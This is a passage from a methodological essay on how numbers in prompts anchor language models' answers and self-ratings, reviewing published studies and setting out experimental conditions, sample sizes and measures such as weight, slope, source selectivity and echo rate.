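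That defence fails if the number is random. One way to tell bias from sensible use of a hint is therefore to keep the number and change its stated source. Jhang does this with SynAnchors questions, using anchors that are 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. In one condition the prompt attributes the anchors to an unrelated random-number generator, and in the other to a "reliable reference source". Source selectivity is the index for the reliable source minus the index for the random one. A model with an index of 0.6 for the reliable source and 0.1 for the random one has a selectivity of 0.5, while a model with 0.6 for both has a selectivity of 0 and is ignoring the source. A model that knows the exact answer may also have a selectivity of 0, because it needs neither number.

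### Why the results conflict

Whether a model already knows the answer explains much of the disagreement between studies. Anchors didn't move Bose's model on facts it knew, and SynAnchors excluded such facts. The same distinction may apply to Jev, an AI decision model. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that Jev answered nine trick questions correctly in all 500 attempts at each. Six of the questions came from earlier research, and the other three were adapted from those. But when the prompt for a shoplifting case began with the total of two dice, the average punishment changed with the total. The trick questions have correct answers that a model can learn, while shoplifting has no single correct punishment.

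Familiarity can't explain why models differ on the same task. In a pricing experiment, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* found an index of 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5, while the other models gave the same price every time. Yang (2026) found a much larger gap between models in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*. Six models were asked to find the language errors in 123 short passages. One prompt said each passage contained exactly two more errors than it did, and another said exactly two fewer, a difference of four errors. Two GPT and two Claude models changed their counts by 3.3 to 3.7 errors between the prompts, an index of 0.82 to 0.94. The index for two Gemini models was about 0.05 or less.

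The Gemini models reported too few errors whatever count the prompt gave, so they were not necessarily better judges. But the GPT and Claude models clearly followed the prompt rather than the passages. When the prompt gave the higher count, they repeated that exact number in 93 to 100 percent of their answers. In one case, GPT-4o found one real error when the prompt gave no count. When told there were six, it listed the same error and five false ones, including spaces that did not exist.

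Supplying the correct count did little to make the models better at finding errors. In a follow-up with 83 passages, it raised the average score for agreement with the true count by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the score for the corrections by only 0.04 on the same scale. Similarly, a model that moves its self-rating toward an accurate average may end up with a rating closer to the truth without being any better at telling which of its answers are wrong.

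Wording matters too. Yang stated the count as a fact in the prompt and told the model to find that many errors, so the models may have been following an instruction rather than anchoring. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar doubt because it simulated price negotiations, in which a seller's opening price is some evidence of what the seller will accept. The earlier scores shown to model judges in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) raise the same kind of doubt. Bose cites a study by Pagliaro of eleven biases in eight models, in which the phrasing of the prompt was the main source of uncertainty for most of the biases, so a result from a single phrasing of a self-rating question would be fragile.

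The format of the answer can also hide or exaggerate an effect. A model that only gives ratings in multiples of ten may show no change when the pull is three points, but jump by ten when the pull is slightly stronger. Calculating probabilities over a fixed list of answers avoids this, but the list limits how far the model can move. Owusu and Feldman's nine options for Gandhi's age ran only from 64 to 79, so their experiment could not have recorded an estimate of 50 or 95.

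### What remedies have achieved

Researchers have reduced anchoring but not eliminated it. Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two fairly small models. The table shows the percentage of SynAnchors questions that were still anchored under five of those remedies.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Ask the model to think carefully | 36.8 | 43.0 |
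| Supply background knowledge | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| Give it another turn to refine its answer | 38.4 | 48.0 |
| Train it further on unanchored answers | 33.3 | 37.0 |
| Have it set a standard before answering | 24.7 | 40.8 |

With about 100 questions, a difference of one or two percentage points is only one or two questions. The most promising remedy had the model set out a standard for its answer and reconsider the question before responding. This cut the share of comparison questions with anchored answers from 38 to 19 percent in Llama and from 43 to 35 percent in Qwen. But in Qwen it also raised the share of decoy questions with anchored answers from 35 to 50 percent, which cancelled out the gain.

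Giving the two models another turn to refine their answers made things worse for both. Self-rating experiments ask for a second answer by design, so some of the change between the two ratings may come from the extra turn rather than the number.

Models trained to reason before answering had the lowest rates of anchoring in SynAnchors, at 22 and 25 percent. They were also large models, so their size may explain part of the result. Lou and Sun's results suggest that asking an ordinary model to reason step by step is not enough to prevent anchoring.

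A low anchoring index is also the wrong goal for self-ratings. A model that never changes its rating has an index of 0, but it doesn't respond to good evidence either. A useful remedy would reduce the effect of random numbers but not of reliable ones, which would raise source selectivity. None of the rates in the table can show whether a remedy did that.

### What to expect from self-ratings

If a model has little settled information about one of its traits, a number in the prompt will probably pull its self-rating strongly. This is an inference from Bose's experiment with invented quantities and Owusu and Feldman's experiment on certainty, neither of which used self-ratings. The effect seems likely to be widespread, since models usually lack a record of their past answers.

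A strong pull is hardest to interpret in these cases. Suppose the model that rates itself at 80 and learns that comparable models average 60 is typically off by 30 points in its first rating, rather than 10. The justified ratings at spreads of 5, 10 and 20 are then 60.5, 62 and 66, while a model that copies the average answers 60 each time. The spread test now has to detect a range of less than 6 points instead of 12. Changing the source is more informative. If the prompt says that a slot machine produced the 60, the justified rating stays at 80, but a model that copies still answers 60.

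To check whether uncertainty makes self-ratings easier to move, a researcher can measure the model's certainty before showing it any numbers. If the model's probabilities are available, their spread over the possible ratings measures certainty directly. Otherwise, the researcher can ask the first question fifty times in separate conversations and see how much the ratings vary. This variation is a poor estimate of the error s, but it suits this test because certainty predicted resistance in Owusu and Feldman's experiment whether or not the model was right.

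Suppose a model rates its accuracy at 80 in 46 of 50 conversations, but its ratings for caution range from 55 to 90. If the findings on factual questions carry over to self-ratings, a decoy should move the caution rating more. If decoys move both ratings equally across many such pairs of traits, the model's certainty does not usefully predict anchoring in its self-ratings.

The same comparison with a real reference distribution would not separate anchoring from updating, because a model that updates should also move less when it is more certain. With a decoy, no movement is justified, however certain the model is.

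Resisting a decoy is not evidence of self-knowledge either. Training may have given the model a stock answer about its accuracy, which it repeats confidently however well it performs. It would give that same answer after seeing the slot machine's number, and also after reading an accurate report that it gets only half its answers right.

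## Choosing the comparison conditions

A decoy tests whether an irrelevant number can change a self-rating. But a second rating can also change because the researcher asked again, added text or mentioned other models. To tell these causes apart, the researcher needs several versions of the prompt, each differing from another in one respect.

### Before the comparison

The first step is to collect self-ratings without showing the model any figures, asking each question 20 to 50 times in fresh conversations. The results show how much the ratings vary by chance, how often the model refuses to answer, and whether it uses only multiples of ten. Some models vary much more than others. When Jhang ran each of 40 estimation prompts twice, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same answer both times on 37 prompts, and gpt-oss-120b on only 14. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026)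 asked each of 18 models each question only once, and acknowledges that the variation between runs is therefore unknown.

Next, the researcher assigns new conversations to the conditions. In each conversation, the model rates itself, reads the text for one condition and rates itself again. The model remembers nothing from other conversations if any memory feature is off, so the researcher can test the same trait in every condition.

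Runs from different conditions should be in random order because commercial services change without notice. During Jhang's study, the catalogue entry for GPT-6.1 Sol alternated within minutes between two versions with different built-in instructions. If all the high-average runs took place on one day and all the low-average runs on the next, a change like this could look like an effect of the numbers.

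The researcher should also settle the analysis plan before running the conditions. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that such experiments are cheap and easy to scale up. This makes it easy to try ten wordings and report only the one that worked. The plan should specify the main comparisons, the smallest difference that would matter, and the rules for dropping traits and handling refusals.

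How refusals are treated can determine whether a result is statistically significant. In a separate experiment on hindsight, Jhang found a significant effect in a Gemini model across the 89 questions with complete answers. The effect was no longer significant when the one missing answer was given the least favourable value.

### The conditions, with sample prompts

The sample prompts below are about accuracy. In every run, the model sees five example questions and then this prompt: "A physics test has 100 questions like these. How many would you answer correctly? Reply with a whole number." After the model replies, the researcher sends the text for one condition, followed by "Please answer the question again." As in the opening example, suppose the model first answers 80, and fifty comparable models really averaged 60, with a standard deviation of 10.

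| Condition | Text before the second question |
|---|---|
| Asking again | None |
| True distribution | "Fifty models similar to you took this test. They averaged 60 correct answers, and 34 of them scored within ten points of that average. Source: measured results." |
| Shifted distribution | The same text, with 50 or 70 in place of 60 |
| Different spread | The same text, with 48 or 19 in place of 34 |
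| Random label | The shifted text, ending "Source: random placeholder numbers." |
| Decoy number | "Someone played a slot machine fifty times. It averaged 60, and 34 of the results were within ten of that average." |
| No numbers | "Wind and differences in water density drive most ocean currents. These currents carry heat away from the tropics and affect the weather along many coasts." |
| Unrelated trait | "Fifty models similar to you took this test. They averaged 60 words per answer, and 34 of them came within ten words of that average. Source: measured results." |
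| Another model | "Another model took this test fifty times. It averaged 60 correct answers, and 34 of its scores were within ten points of that average. Source: measured results." |

**Asking again** measures the effect of the revision framing and the extra turn. It works only if the request is neutral and identical in every condition. "Are you sure?", for example, suggests a mistake. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* shows how a small difference between conditions can confound the comparison. Models scored texts from 0 to 5 with no extra information, with a note that the text was a revision, or with that note plus an attempt number and a random earlier score. Adding all three details lowered GPT-4.1's scores by an average of 0.41 points compared with no extra information. Because the attempt number and the earlier score always appeared together, the researchers could not isolate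 the effect of the score. A version that left out only the score would have let them do so.

**The true distribution** shows how the model responds to real information, but the researcher has to test the comparison models to get it. If their average is close to the model's first rating, this condition reveals little, because a model that updates on the figures and one that ignores them will give nearly the same answer.

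**Shifted distributions** isolate the effect of the average. The researcher should shift the average both up and down, since high decoys had more effect than low ones in Owusu and Feldman's experiment. In the example, 50 and 70 are both below the first rating of 80, so moving toward either would lower the rating. Harder questions, on which the model rates itself near 60, would put one average on each side of its rating. Shifts also fail near the ends of the scale. For example, fifty scores capped at 100 can't follow a bell curve with an average of 95 and a standard deviation of 10.

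**A different spread** changes how much weight the average should get, so the justified answers are 64 and 76, as calculated earlier. A model may fail to adjust because it doesn't work out what "48 of them within ten points" implies. Testing the model on the equivalent problem about an examiner's marks can check for this.

**The random label** condition differs from the shifted distributions only in the source line, so any difference in results is due to the stated source. The model may not believe the label, because a realistic report about fifty models doesn't look random. Calling the figures placeholders at least gives a reason for their presence.

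The decoy condition, a slot machine, keeps the numbers but doesn't mention other models. If the placeholder figures change the model's rating and the slot machine figures don't, the model may be treating the placeholders as evidence even though they are labelled as placeholders. Both conditions need a low and a high version, such as 50 and 70, to calculate an anchoring index.

**Figures for an unrelated trait** test whether any statistic about similar models moves the rating. The trait must actually be unrelated. Average caution scores, for instance, could be evidence about accuracy, or simply create a good or bad impression of such models. Answer length is safer, although the researcher should check that it doesn't predict accuracy on the test.

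**Figures for another model** help test whether the revision depends on whose results are shown. These figures still carry some information. If models typically differ from each other by the same 10 points, the earlier formula with a single comparison model gives a justified rating of about 73. This condition is usefully paired with one that attributes the same figures to the model itself ("You took this test fifty times"), which would justify a rating close to 60. The other model should remain unnamed, because a score of 60 from a model known to be weak would suggest that the questions are easy and could justify raising the rating.

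### The closest template

Jhang's experiment is the closest published template for the random-label comparison, although it used factual questions rather than self-ratings. It attributed the same high and low numbers to a random or a reliable source, and a further condition gave no number. The 50 questions included 30 from SynAnchors and 20 new ones, and every prompt went into a separate conversation.

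Jhang calculated the anchoring index from logarithms because the answers ranged from small to very large. The table gives the results when models answered with a single number. The second column shows how often they were right on a smaller set of practice questions without an anchor. Selectivity can differ by 0.01 from the gap between the two indices because of rounding and missing answers.

| Model | Already correct | Index, random source | Index, reliable source | Source selectivity |
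|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 85% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 80% | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 | −0.37 | −1.32 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ignored the random numbers but moved almost halfway to the same numbers when they were attributed to a reliable source. This is the desired pattern, but the models may have moved too far. If GPT-6.1 Sol had kept its correct answers and moved all the way to the supplied figures on the other questions, its index would have been about 0.2 rather than 0.43, so it probably replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. The comparison is rough because the practice questions were different from the main ones, but it is a reason not to equate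 high source selectivity with good judgement.

The figures for the last two models are almost meaningless. The 95 percent confidence interval for the random-source index runs from −0.92 to 0.97 for gpt-oss-120b and from −0.20 to 2.24 for Qwen3-8B. Each index compares one answer after the high number with one answer after the low number, and the high number is only 2.25 times the low one. If the answer after the high number is double the other by chance, the index is 0.85.

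Most of these results did not come from confirmatory tests, which test hypotheses fixed in advance. Jhang's plan excluded models that already knew too many of the practice answers, because a model that knows the answer may rightly ignore both sources. This removed GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini settings from the confirmatory anchoring tests. Qwen3-8B served only as a descriptive benchmark. For Claude and gpt-oss-120b, simulations based on the practice data showed that 50 questions were too few to test source selectivity reliably, so no model had a confirmatory test of source selectivity, the measure that matters most here. The remaining tests found no significant effect of random numbers on Claude or gpt-oss-120b, though the gpt-oss-120b result is very weak evidence.

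A self-rating experiment needs some changes to this template. There may be no true value on which to base the low and high averages, so the experimenter can set them equally far below and above the model's typical first rating. A trait that the model gives the same stock rating in every conversation is the equivalent of a known fact. Dropping all such traits would make self-ratings in general look easier to move than they are, so it is better to keep them and report them separately.

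The answer format should also stay the same throughout. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the average random-source index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b.

### What extra text does by itself

Text without any numbers can change a model's answers, and text about the model may change them more. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) measured this effect in ten models from nine developers. Each model wrote a description of itself and then made 110 choices between pairs of short options, such as a rounded figure or an exact one for a headline. The study compared the model's choices under a standard instruction with those it made after reading various texts of about 500 words. A score of 1 means the model chose each option as often after reading a text as it did under the standard instruction.

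| What the model read | Similarity to its usual choices |
|---|---|
| The standard instruction again | 0.979 |
| No instruction | 0.960 |
| Prose about ocean currents | 0.954 |
| Prose about everyday scenes | 0.943 |
| Another model's self-description | 0.926 |
| Its own self-description | 0.918 |

Comparison texts are needed to tell whether models change because they read about themselves. Another model's description had a similar effect, so most of the shift did not depend on the description being the model's own. Unrelated prose also accounted for part of the shift. The gap between a model's own description and prose about ocean currents was 0.037 (95 percent interval 0.011 to 0.068). The gap for everyday scenes was smaller and could have been chance, and there was no clear gap when the texts were only 100 words long.

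Babu and colleagues also caution that self-descriptions differ from prose in more than their subject, because they use the first person and some contain directions or refusals to state preferences. Each text also replaced the standard instruction instead of coming after it. Removing the instruction without replacing it lowered the score to 0.960, so the content about ocean currents may have had very little effect.

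A self-rating experiment should add the comparison text to the prompt and keep the rest of the prompt fixed. One added passage should be about an unrelated subject and contain no numbers. Another should be about the same subject as the comparison figures but give no scores, for example "Fifty models similar to you took this test, and their scores are not yet available." If only the second passage moves the rating, mentioning other models has an effect even without their scores.

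Babu and colleagues prepared their prose in a way that is easy to copy. They had a language model write passages at matched lengths and in two styles, in case the mood of a single passage affected the answers. The passages contained no opinions or values, and they screened them for words that appeared in the test questions.

### Implausible numbers and recognisable tests

A decoy needs to be a number the model could give as an answer. On a 0-to-100 scale, a slot machine's 4,000 is not a possible rating, so a model's failure to move toward it would be little evidence of whether the model would move toward a 50 or a 70.

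The same caution applies to reference distributions. If a model that rates itself at 80 is told that similar models averaged 3, that average looks like an error, and staying at 80 is reasonable. To avoid this, the researcher can ask the model in the preliminary runs what average it would expect, then choose shifted values that are not far from its answer.

A model may still recognise a plausible decoy as part of an experiment. Wheels of fortune and slot machines are famous from research on anchoring, and a model that recognises the set-up might ignore the number but follow a less conspicuous one. Telling a model the purpose of the study did not reduce anchoring in Bose's experiment, but that was one model. A less obvious decoy, such as "Form 70" at the top of the page, can check for this. If ratings follow the form number but not the slot machine's number, the slot machine condition underestimates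 number copying.

Hiding the question among unrelated ones is another possible remedy, but there is little evidence for it so far. Bosnjakovic gave models short passages with blanks to fill in, scoring one blank and including three unrelated ones to make the purpose less obvious. Removing the unrelated blanks barely changed GPT-5's average, from 4.65 to 4.64 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the two versions used different passages, so Bosnjakovic couldn't tell whether individual answers had changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. Bosnjakovic recommends repeating the same items with and without the extra blanks. For self-ratings, this means asking about the same traits under the same conditions twice, once alone and once among unrelated questions.

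### False figures

Shifted distributions usually require the researcher to state something false. Jhang attributed deliberately wrong numbers to a "reliable reference source", and *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* presented random scores as real evaluations. It is better to avoid this where possible, because invented scores for a real, named model could mislead people who later read the transcripts. Models trained on published transcripts could also learn to distrust the figures in such prompts, which would weaken later experiments.

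Alternatively, the researcher can select real results. From fifty tested models, they can pick ten that average 50 and another ten that average 70, with similar spreads. They can then truthfully write "Ten of the fifty models that took this test averaged 50" in one version and report 70 in the other. Reporting only ten models may raise doubts about how they were chosen, but those doubts apply equally to both versions.

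Another option is to warn the model in every prompt that some of the figures in the study are invented. This is honest, but it gives the model good reason to revise less, so the experiment needs more data to detect the revisions.

A hypothetical question ("Suppose similar models averaged 50. How would you rate yourself?") also avoids a false claim, but it invites the model to work out what someone should answer. That tests its reasoning about evidence rather than whether its own rating changes, so the question works better as a supplementary condition than as a main one.

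### How many traits and how many runs

More runs make the result for one trait more precise, but they can't show whether it holds for other traits. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave 24,000 scores, but for only 20 texts. The added information lowered its scores by an average of 0.71 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.25 to 1.14. The interval is wide because the researchers calculated it by resampling the texts, and the effect varied greatly from text to text. Treating the 24,000 scores as independent would have made the interval much narrower and overstated how certain the result was for other texts.

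Traits play the same role in a self-rating experiment. Suppose the true difference between two conditions varies across traits with a standard deviation of b, and the change between a model's two ratings varies from run to run with a standard deviation of r. With K traits and n runs per trait in each condition, the standard error of the average difference is

√(b²/K + 2r²/(K·n))

More runs shrink only the second term. The table assumes, for illustration, that b is 6 points and r is 8.

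| Traits | Runs per trait in each condition | Total runs per condition | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 1.1 |

Twenty traits with ten runs each give a more precise answer than five traits with 200 runs each, with a fifth as many runs in total, but the traits must be reasonably distinct. Accuracy in algebra and accuracy in geometry are nearly the same trait, so the analysis should group them and resample the whole group. If the researcher only cares about one trait, the runs are the right unit to resample, but the conclusion applies only to that trait and that wording.

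Bosnjakovic pooled several hundred answers per developer from only three or four models, and warns that the significance tests overstate the evidence because answers from one model tend to resemble each other. A claim about language models in general needs models from several developers, with separate results for each model.

### A minimum design and a fuller one

The smallest useful experiment has five conditions: asking again, low and high averages from a measured source, and the same two averages with the random label. With 20 traits and ten runs per trait in each condition, this takes 1,000 conversations per model, plus 400 short ones beforehand to measure the variation in first ratings.

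Under the assumptions above, and with averages 20 points apart, this design would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a source selectivity of about 0.25. That is enough to detect an effect like the 0.47 Jhang found for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude, but probably not one like the 0.18 found for Gemini. The design can show that a model responds to the source of a number, but not that it gives good evidence the right weight. Adding a narrow and a wide spread would begin to test the weighting, but would require 400 more conversations.

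A fuller design has 40 traits and all nine conditions in the table of prompts. It uses low and high versions of the decoy, the unrelated trait and the figures for another model, and adds low and high figures attributed to the model itself. With both numberless passages, this makes 18 versions of the prompt. Ten runs per trait for each version come to 7,200 conversations per model, and fifty preliminary ratings per trait add 2,000 more. The total of 9,200 is well below the 24,000 scores per model that *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* requested. Any money left over should go to more traits, a second wording of each prompt and models from other developers before more runs.

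## Measuring how the ratings moved

Each conversation in the experiment gives a first and a second rating. One summary of how they differ is not enough, because a model that weighs the evidence can have the same average rating as one that copies half the time. The results below are invented to illustrate the measures. They concern one trait, on which the model's first rating averages 80 in every condition.

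| Condition (invented data) | Average second rating |
|---|---|
| Asking again | 79 |
| Average of 60, labelled reliable | 70 |
| Average of 75, labelled reliable | 77 |
| Average of 60, labelled random | 78 |
| Average of 75, labelled random | 79 |

### Weight on the reference

A researcher can calculate the weight on the reference from the model's two ratings:

weight = (second rating − first rating) ÷ (reference mean − first rating)

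The reliable averages of 60 and 75 give weights of 0.5 and 0.6, and the random ones give 0.1 and 0.2.

These weights are too high, because the rating fell by one point even when the model saw no figures. Subtracting that point gives weights of 0.45 and 0.40 for the reliable averages and 0.05 and 0 for the random ones. The correction is larger for the average of 75, because one point is a fifth of the distance to it.

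In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) applied the same formula to eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each model estimated how likely a claim was to be true, read another agent's estimate and answered again. In Llama-3.1-8B, 41 percent of the revised estimates fell outside the range between the model's first estimate and the other agent's. Drift may explain most of these, because the model also changed its answers when no other agent was mentioned, and only 4 percent of its revised estimates left the range against the direction of that drift.

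The weight becomes unstable when the first rating is close to the reference mean, because the formula then divides by a small number. Suppose the reference mean is 75 and the second rating is 77. A first rating of 80 gives a weight of 0.6. If chance had made the first rating 76, the weight would be −1, and if it had been 74, the weight would be 3. At exactly 75, the weight is undefined. A few runs with first ratings this close to the mean can dominate an average over hundreds of runs.

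Dhayalkar therefore calculated weights only where the two estimates were at least 30 percentage points apart, which left 5,040 of 8,820 measurements per model. Even then, between 4.7 and 24.2 percent of the updates had a negative weight, meaning that the model moved away from the other agent's estimate. As explained earlier, such a move can be justified in self-ratings. When first ratings vary by chance, dropping close pairs also favors runs whose first rating happened to be far from the other estimate. Dividing the average change by the average distance keeps every run and avoids most of the instability.

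Another solution is for the researcher to choose the first answer. Dhayalkar wrote it into the chat history as if each model had already given it. This gives full control over the distance, but the first self-rating is then not the model's own.

The weight can also depend on the distance. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found in six experiments that people gave less weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. When the advice was close, they often kept their first answer. A language model that answers in multiples of five could show the same pattern simply because it can't move by two points. A weight measured at one distance may therefore not apply at another, so the results should also include the change in points.

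A weight between 0 and 1 can be converted into how precise someone considers the advice relative to their own estimate, provided that they combine the two by averaging. The conversion, given in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), is to divide the weight by one minus the weight. A weight of 0.8 implies that they consider the advice four times as precise. The invented model's weight of 0.45 gives a ratio of about 0.8, so it treats the average of similar models as slightly less informative than its own first rating. In the benchmark derived earlier, this ratio is s²/t², which the researcher can estimate separately.

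### Slope and source selectivity

The slope compares two supplied means and doesn't use the first rating:

slope = (second rating after the high mean − second rating after the low mean) ÷ (high mean − low mean)

This is the anchoring index applied to reference means. It is (77 − 70) ÷ (75 − 60), or 0.47, for the reliable averages and (79 − 78) ÷ 15, or 0.07, for the random ones. A one-point drop from being asked again affects both ratings equally, so it cancels out.

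A model that always rates itself ten points above the mean has a slope of 1, so a slope of 1 doesn't prove copying. The slope can also be 0 when ratings shift a lot, if they shift by the same amount for every mean. Testing only two means can't show whether the relationship is curved. For example, a model might ignore means close to its own rating and follow distant ones, and detecting that would take a third or fourth mean.

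With several means, the researcher can fit a regression instead. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, argue that weights based on ratios of differences "pose several measurement problems" and propose regression weights in their place. For self-ratings, a simple version is

second rating = a + b × supplied mean + c × first rating

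where b is the slope and c shows how much of the first rating persists. In a mixed-effects version, a, b and c can differ between traits. Nothing is divided by a small distance, so runs in which the first rating equals the supplied mean can stay in. Rebholz and colleagues developed the method for people taking advice, but they say that it also suits research on anchoring and belief updating.

Source selectivity is the slope for reliable figures minus the slope for random ones:

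selectivity = 0.47 − 0.07 = 0.40

The same selectivity of 0.40 could come from slopes of 0.90 and 0.50, where the 0.50 means that the model moves its rating halfway toward a random number. Readers therefore need both slopes to interpret selectivity. Ratings from 0 to 100 don't need the logarithms that Jhang used.

### What the uncertainty allows

The invented results are meaningful only if they come from enough runs. The table gives approximate 95 percent intervals for ten and for a hundred runs per condition, assuming the change between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 8 points across runs. The table uses the corrected weights, and the calculation treats the average first rating of 80 as exact.

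| Measure (invented data) | Estimate | Interval, 10 runs | Interval, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, reliable average of 60 | 0.45 | 0.10 to 0.80 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Weight, reliable average of 75 | 0.40 | −1.00 to 1.80 | −0.04 to 0.84 |
| Slope, reliable | 0.47 | 0.00 to 0.93 | 0.32 to 0.61 |
| Slope, random | 0.07 | −0.40 to 0.53 | −0.08 to 0.21 |
| Source selectivity | 0.40 | −0.26 to 1.06 | 0.19 to 0.61 |

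With ten runs, a selectivity of 0.40 is compatible with a model that ignores the source and with one that follows reliable figures completely and random ones not at all. The experiment was too small to show whether the model distinguishes between sources, so an interval that includes 0 shouldn't be reported as evidence that it doesn't.

A hundred runs clearly show that the model responds to the source. The slope for reliable figures is close to 0.5, the justified value at a spread of 10, and far from the 0.2 and 0.8 that would be justified at a wide and a narrow spread, respectively. But the researcher still can't rule out that random numbers have an effect, because the interval for their slope reaches 0.21.

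The weight for the average of 75 is the least certain figure in both columns. Its interval is four times as wide as the one for the average of 60 because its distance is a quarter as long. Selectivity is less certain than either slope because it combines the noise of four conditions. These intervals are for a single trait, so they don't apply to self-ratings in general.

### A shift that barely depends on the number

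*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, a study of model judges that were shown prior scores, illustrates why a slope needs a baseline. Its eight models produced 185,271 valid scores on the scale from 0 to 5. Compared with no extra information, the full set of details (revision note, attempt number and random earlier score) lowered the average score of every model, although the drop for Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.009 points and could have been chance.

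The researchers then examined GPT-4.1 more closely on one piece of creative writing. The score averaged 5.00 without extra information, 4.80 with the revision note, and 4.36 with the attempt number and earlier score. The full set of details raised the probability that the score began with a 4 from 7 percent to almost 100 percent, but this probability was nearly the same whether the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9.

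A flat slope like this is evidence against copying. A model that repeated the earlier score would have answered 1.0 in one case and 3.9 in another. GPT-4.1's average was also higher than every score it saw. The response looks more like a reaction to learning that the text had already received a low score.

Weak anchoring is harder to rule out, because the first digit is a coarse measure. If GPT-4.1 had moved a fifth of the way from 5.0 toward the earlier score, it would have answered 4.2 after seeing 1.0 and about 4.8 after seeing 3.9, and both answers begin with a 4.

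The design also can't show that a number caused the drop from 4.80 to 4.36, because the earlier score never appeared without the attempt number. The researchers say that isolating the number's effect would require a matched template with an irrelevant number. Every earlier score shown was also a failing one, below the 4.0 threshold for accepting a text. Adding passing scores would test whether the drop depends on seeing a failing score.

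On a different text, a summary, GPT-4.1's scores rose by 0.27 points for each additional point in the earlier score, and the total drop from the condition without extra information was 0.43 points. A warning to disregard earlier scores reduced this slope to −0.01, but the drop was still 0.46 points. Someone who measured only the slope would have concluded that the warning worked. The opposite mistake would be to treat a flat slope as evidence of a reaction. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B had flat slopes in similar tests, but their scores had hardly moved, so there was no reaction to explain.

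The equivalent check in a self-rating experiment is to compare every condition with one in which the model is simply asked again. If the invented model had answered 70 after both reliable averages, its slope would be 0, but its answers would still be nine points below its rating without figures.

### Exact matches

Averages can't show whether a model copied. Suppose that the invented model repeats the reliable average in half its runs and sticks to 80 in the other half. Its ratings then average 70 after the 60 and 77.5 after the 75, almost exactly as in the table, although no single answer was a compromise. The echo rate exposes this:

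echo rate = answers within a set tolerance of a supplied number ÷ all valid answers

The echo rate is at least 50 percent for the half-copying model and close to 0 for a model that answers about 70 every time it is shown the 60.

Some matches happen by chance, because models give a few ratings much more often than others. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78 and 92 percent of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. GPT-5.2 gave a rating of 95 in 42 percent of cases. If a researcher showed it a reference mean of 95, many of its ratings would match without any copying.

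A model may give the number it was shown even if it would have given that number anyway, so the researcher can count how often it does so without seeing the number. In the prior-score study, GPT-4.1 sorted 219 messages into three classes, and the researchers assigned a wrong class to each message. The model chose that class for 11.4 percent of messages when the prompt didn't mention it, and for 18.7 percent when the prompt presented it as an earlier result. Only the difference of 7.3 percentage points can count as an effect of the added information. For self-ratings, the researcher can take the share of runs that answered 60 after seeing an average of 60, and subtract the share that answered 60 after seeing an average of 75.

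Using a less common reference mean, such as 62, reduces chance matches but can hide real copying, because a model that rounds will answer 60. A wider tolerance catches these rounded copies but also admits more chance matches. The analysis should also separate matches with the reference mean from matches with other numbers in the prompt, such as the number of models, and from repeats of the model's own first rating. Matching the reference mean can be justified when the first rating is very unreliable.

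Jhang's story problems about base rates show why a lower echo rate is not necessarily an improvement. Each story contained three percentages. Models answered on scales from 0 to 7, 13, 15, 23 or 100, with decimals allowed, and Jhang converted the answers to percentages. An answer counted as an echo if it came within 0.75 percentage points of a number in the story. On the smaller scales, it also counted if the unconverted answer came within 0.25 of a number in the story.

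At first, smaller scales seemed to help Qwen3-8B. Its echo rate fell from 44 percent on the 0-to-100 scale to 9 percent on the 0-to-13 scale, and its average error fell from 33 to 21 percentage points. Jhang then ran a preregistered follow-up with four models, including Qwen3-8B, and counted exact matches. The stories gave the information either as percentages or as counts of people.

| Answer scale | Exact matches, percentages | Exact matches, counts | Added error, percentages | Added error, counts |
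|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 40 of 128 | 7 of 128 | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| 0 to 13 | 1 of 128 | 0 of 128 | 6.8 points | 8.2 points |
| 0 to 15 | 2 of 128 | 0 of 128 | 6.8 points | 11.5 points |

Exact matches almost disappeared, but the answers became less accurate. Some of the drop in matches was inevitable because the smallest count in the stories was 22, and no permitted answer on the smaller scales could match it. A model can also copy a value without copying its digits, for example by turning 30 percent into 3.9 on a 0-to-13 scale. When Jhang converted the answers and compared them with the numbers in the stories, allowing a small tolerance, the scales made no significant difference. Jhang therefore does not treat fewer matches as evidence of less copying. Nor were they a sign of better updating, since the errors grew.

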